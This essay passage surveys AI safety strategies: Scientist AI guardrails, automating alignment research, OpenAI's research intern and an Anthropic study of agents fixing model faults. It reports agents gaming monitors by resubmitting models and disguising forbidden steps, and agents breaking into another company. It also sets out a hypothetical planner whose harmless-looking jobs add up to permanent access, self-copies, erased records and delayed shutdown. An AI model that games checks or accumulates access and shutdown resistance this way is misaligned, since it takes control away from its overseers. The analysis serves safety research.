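Suppose a coding agent is about to delete some files, and someone asks Scientist AI whether this would cause serious harm. In this invented example, Scientist AI gives a weight of 0.8 to the theory that the files are leftovers, which would make the chance of harm 0.001, and a weight of 0.2 to the theory that they are customer records, which would make it 0.9. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.18. A system that used only the likelier theory would report a risk of 0.001. If the company blocks any action with a risk above 0.01, Scientist AI's estimate is high enough to block the deletion. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents in this way, as well as for ordinary science.

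In principle, each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer for its effect on the world. A forecast could still influence an election, so Bengio and colleagues would ask for predictions about a world in which the AI didn't exist. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its answers would be closer to the correct probabilities. That would be a great advantage over designs whose limits weaken as the AI becomes more capable, but it depends on methods that, when the paper came out, researchers had tried only on short theories in particular fields.

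Even if Scientist AI is accurate, a user could still make it part of an agent by asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. The AI itself would only be estimating probabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest having another copy of the AI block dangerous questions and answers. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

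### A stage on the way to superintelligence

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith described a "sweet spot" in AI development, a period when AI can greatly strengthen safety research but can't yet disempower people, given the protections in place. People would use that period to learn how to handle the more capable systems that come next.

Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research focuses on an AI that can safely do all the thinking in the field at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the lesser system. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. He also expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of research at this level, so there will probably be a period when someone has such AI researchers and no one has yet lost control.

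The period when AI can greatly help safety research but cannot yet disempower people might be very short, because AI that speeds up safety research can also speed up the development of more capable AI. Nobody knows where either threshold is, but suppose AI can greatly help safety research once it can finish tasks that take a person a month, and can disempower people once it can finish tasks that take four months. The task length would have to double twice between those points, which would take about seven months at the rate Faisal reported, one doubling every 3.6 months. If AI progressed twice as fast, it would take less than four months.

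Safety research may also benefit more slowly than capability research if only safety research has to wait for people to check each result. The period could then end before the safety results are ready. Carlsmith therefore considers deliberate restraint in developing more capable AI extremely important, although he doubts countries could sustain a long global pause.

The five strategies rest on different thresholds and assumptions.

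| Strategy | Work for the AI | Limit it must respect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Separate services, including the development of new ones | No system holds a broad goal, however able it is | The services don't start to behave like one agent |
| Yudkowsky's decisive task | One act that stops others from building uncontrolled superintelligence | Enough ability for the act, without freedom to choose larger aims | Such an AI can be kept to its task |
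| Bounded AI | Demanding work in one field | Too weak elsewhere to take control | Useful and dangerous skills can be separated |
| Bengio and colleagues' designs | Specialised jobs, or questions about the world | Goals, range of action or intelligence must be missing or small | Nobody adds the missing part |
| Carlsmith's sweet spot | Research on AI safety | Unable to disempower people, given current protections | The period lasts long enough, and people can recognise good research |

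### Research in small assignments

Companies are already dividing AI research into assignments for agents. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

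People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, which so far fits Drexler's expectation about strategy. The agents also needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

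OpenAI says it can't assume safety work will keep pace with capability. In a post at about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 tests the plan for safety research more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, power-seeking and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each fault, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model. In March, another Anthropic-affiliated project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had used an agent to reduce several faults with little human help.

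Each agent in the August study worked in a loop:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
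5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent started again, for up to 48 hours in all.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy cases. They also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general ability by clearly lowering its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

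The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved the models on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, according to Anthropic.

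The comparison favored the agents. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably owes something to luck, and the researchers never saw their ideas tested and couldn't improve them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, which may be the more useful finding for delegation. The study's designers contributed most by choosing what to measure.

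Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This result is encouraging because the strategy eventually needs weaker systems to make stronger ones safe. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the two models were close in ability.

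The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheats and reported none as a winning method, but they caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The assignment encouraged some of the cheating. "Get the highest score you can in 48 hours" has the same form as "make as much profit as possible by Friday", so it isn't a task by Arbital's definition.

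### When nobody can mark the answer

Carlsmith divides research by how people can judge it. They can judge some work by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they can test a hypothesis with experiments or check a proof. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about an argument and decide whether it convinces them. The Anthropic study belongs mainly to the first kind, but the question of whether good behaviour in today's models is evidence about a superintelligence is much closer to conceptual research.

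Bounding a task doesn't make the result easier to judge. The assignment "Write a case by Friday that this model is safe to release" can have a clear end, but readers may still be unable to tell whether the case is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where clear criteria are lacking and human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding how to steer a whole body of research is one such task, so a manager who divides a research programme into small, checkable pieces still faces a fuzzy task when putting them together.

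Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but the paper predicts that mistakes in automated research will be harder to find. Suppose 50 agents each test a different safety method and all report success. If every agent relied on the same faulty test for deception, the 50 reports may amount to only one piece of evidence. Some arguments about superintelligence might also be too difficult for any person to follow.

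Carlsmith proposes automating the research that experiments can check and using it to improve the tools for judging the rest. He thinks this has a real chance of working. It would be much harder if the AI were scheming, because the AI could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. People would then need ways of checking the research that work even when the AI is trying to defeat them.

Computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts the plan to build an AI scientist first and have it solve safety before anyone releases more powerful systems. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that there will be no interval between the AI scientist and the more powerful systems, because abilities advance unevenly and many companies release systems as they develop them. Events in 2026 support his argument. OpenAI announced its research intern in the same month it launched GPT-6 Astra, and agents in its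 tests had already broken into another company.

Barak also doubts that one brilliant insight will make AI safe. He expects safety to need many imperfect layers of protection, which take years to put in place. An AI could discover a better protection, but the discovery alone wouldn't make companies install it. Researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020.

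This is a strong objection to waiting for an AI scientist, but not to giving agents bounded safety work now. Barak expects AI to do a growing share of safety research, and he wants companies to always spend a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety. If protection consists of many layers, much of the work of building them may fit into small assignments like those in the Anthropic study.

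### Harmless steps towards an unreviewed aim

Even if every assignment is finishable and someone checks each result, the sequence can serve an aim that nobody has examined. Suppose a company tells a planning agent to keep its website as reliable as possible. This goal has no end, so the company lets the planner act only by requesting small jobs, and a different manager approves each one. Over six months, it makes these requests:

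- Give the repair agent a password that doesn't expire, because a night-time repair failed when the old one ran out.
- Keep a working copy of the repair agent at a second data centre, in case of fire.
- Send alarms to the repair agent first, so that false ones don't wake the staff.
- Delete activity records after a week instead of a year, to save storage.
- Require two days' notice before anyone switches the repair agent off, because the last shutdown took the website down.

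Each job takes an afternoon and has a sensible reason. Together, the jobs leave the company with an agent that has permanent access and a spare copy of itself, receives warnings before people do, leaves few records and is slow to switch off. No manager approved that arrangement, because none of the requests described it.

This can happen even if the planner doesn't want power or survival. It only has to look for the next step that would improve reliability, request it and look again, so the cycle continues after each job ends. A user who keeps asking Scientist AI for an agent's next move creates the same kind of cycle, and a department of people with a reliability target could create one without any AI.

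Anthropic reports an experiment in which teams of AI agents working towards a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. This suggests that dividing work among agents can itself make the results less aligned. Drexler's services could have this problem even if each one behaved well alone.

Smaller jobs give people more chances to step in. The company in the example would have had fewer if one agent had made all the changes without being asked. The managers' mistake was to review the jobs separately. They could have kept a list of everything each job left in place, including passwords, copies and changes to the off switch, and had one person review the whole list before approving the next request. Permissions that expire by default would also have helped.

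These measures should work reasonably well against a planner of about human ability, whose steps people can follow. A far more capable planner could spread the steps over thousands of jobs in several organisations, with an innocent reason for each. People might then have the full list and still not recognise the steps' combined effect.

### Longer jobs and less supervision

Companies have a strong commercial reason to review agents' work less often. Suppose a researcher needs ten minutes to check an agent's work. The researcher can supervise six agents if each needs a check every hour, and 48 if each can work for eight hours between checks. The company then gets eight times as much work, even if every assignment remains bounded.

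According to OpenAI's figures, its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as 2026 went on. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. With that much use, waiting for a person to read the results can easily become the slowest part of the work.

Restricting one system may also shift work to others. In August OpenAI tightened security around Astra, and the following week it allocated 59% less computing power to training and experiments with models of that class. Greater use of its other models made up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests a company can limit its most dangerous model without leaving its computers idle. But limiting one model may do little to slow research overall, so other models could soon reach the same level.

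Most everyday uses of AI don't need much autonomy or the strongest model. People often ask for facts, summaries or ideas, and an answer completes the job. AlphaFold shows that a system confined to one question can also be valuable at the frontier of science. Drexler argues that human guidance helps make a product useful, because customers have to say what they want and whether they got it. OpenAI's own results support him for now. People had to intervene in over half of the successful longer tasks, so more tasks would probably have failed without them.

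That commercial reason for supervision will weaken as agents improve. Once an agent succeeds without help, each check takes time and seldom changes the result, so safety is the only remaining reason to check. A company that keeps checking could then lose business to one that doesn't, unless customers or the law require both to check.

In much open-ended work, people can set the broad goal themselves and delegate bounded tasks to AI. A board can decide each month what a company should do next, and a laboratory can choose its next experiment after seeing the last result. This is slower than letting an AI decide, but the delay is often small compared with the time that manufacturing, clinical trials or negotiations take.

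Defending a computer network is harder to divide into bounded tasks. If an AI attacker can move from one machine to the next in minutes, the defending agent can't wait for a manager to approve each step. The company would have to give it standing authority to act, which is the kind of tactical control that Drexler expects competition to shift to AI. The company could still limit the agent's permissions to its own machines, but the work would continue indefinitely.
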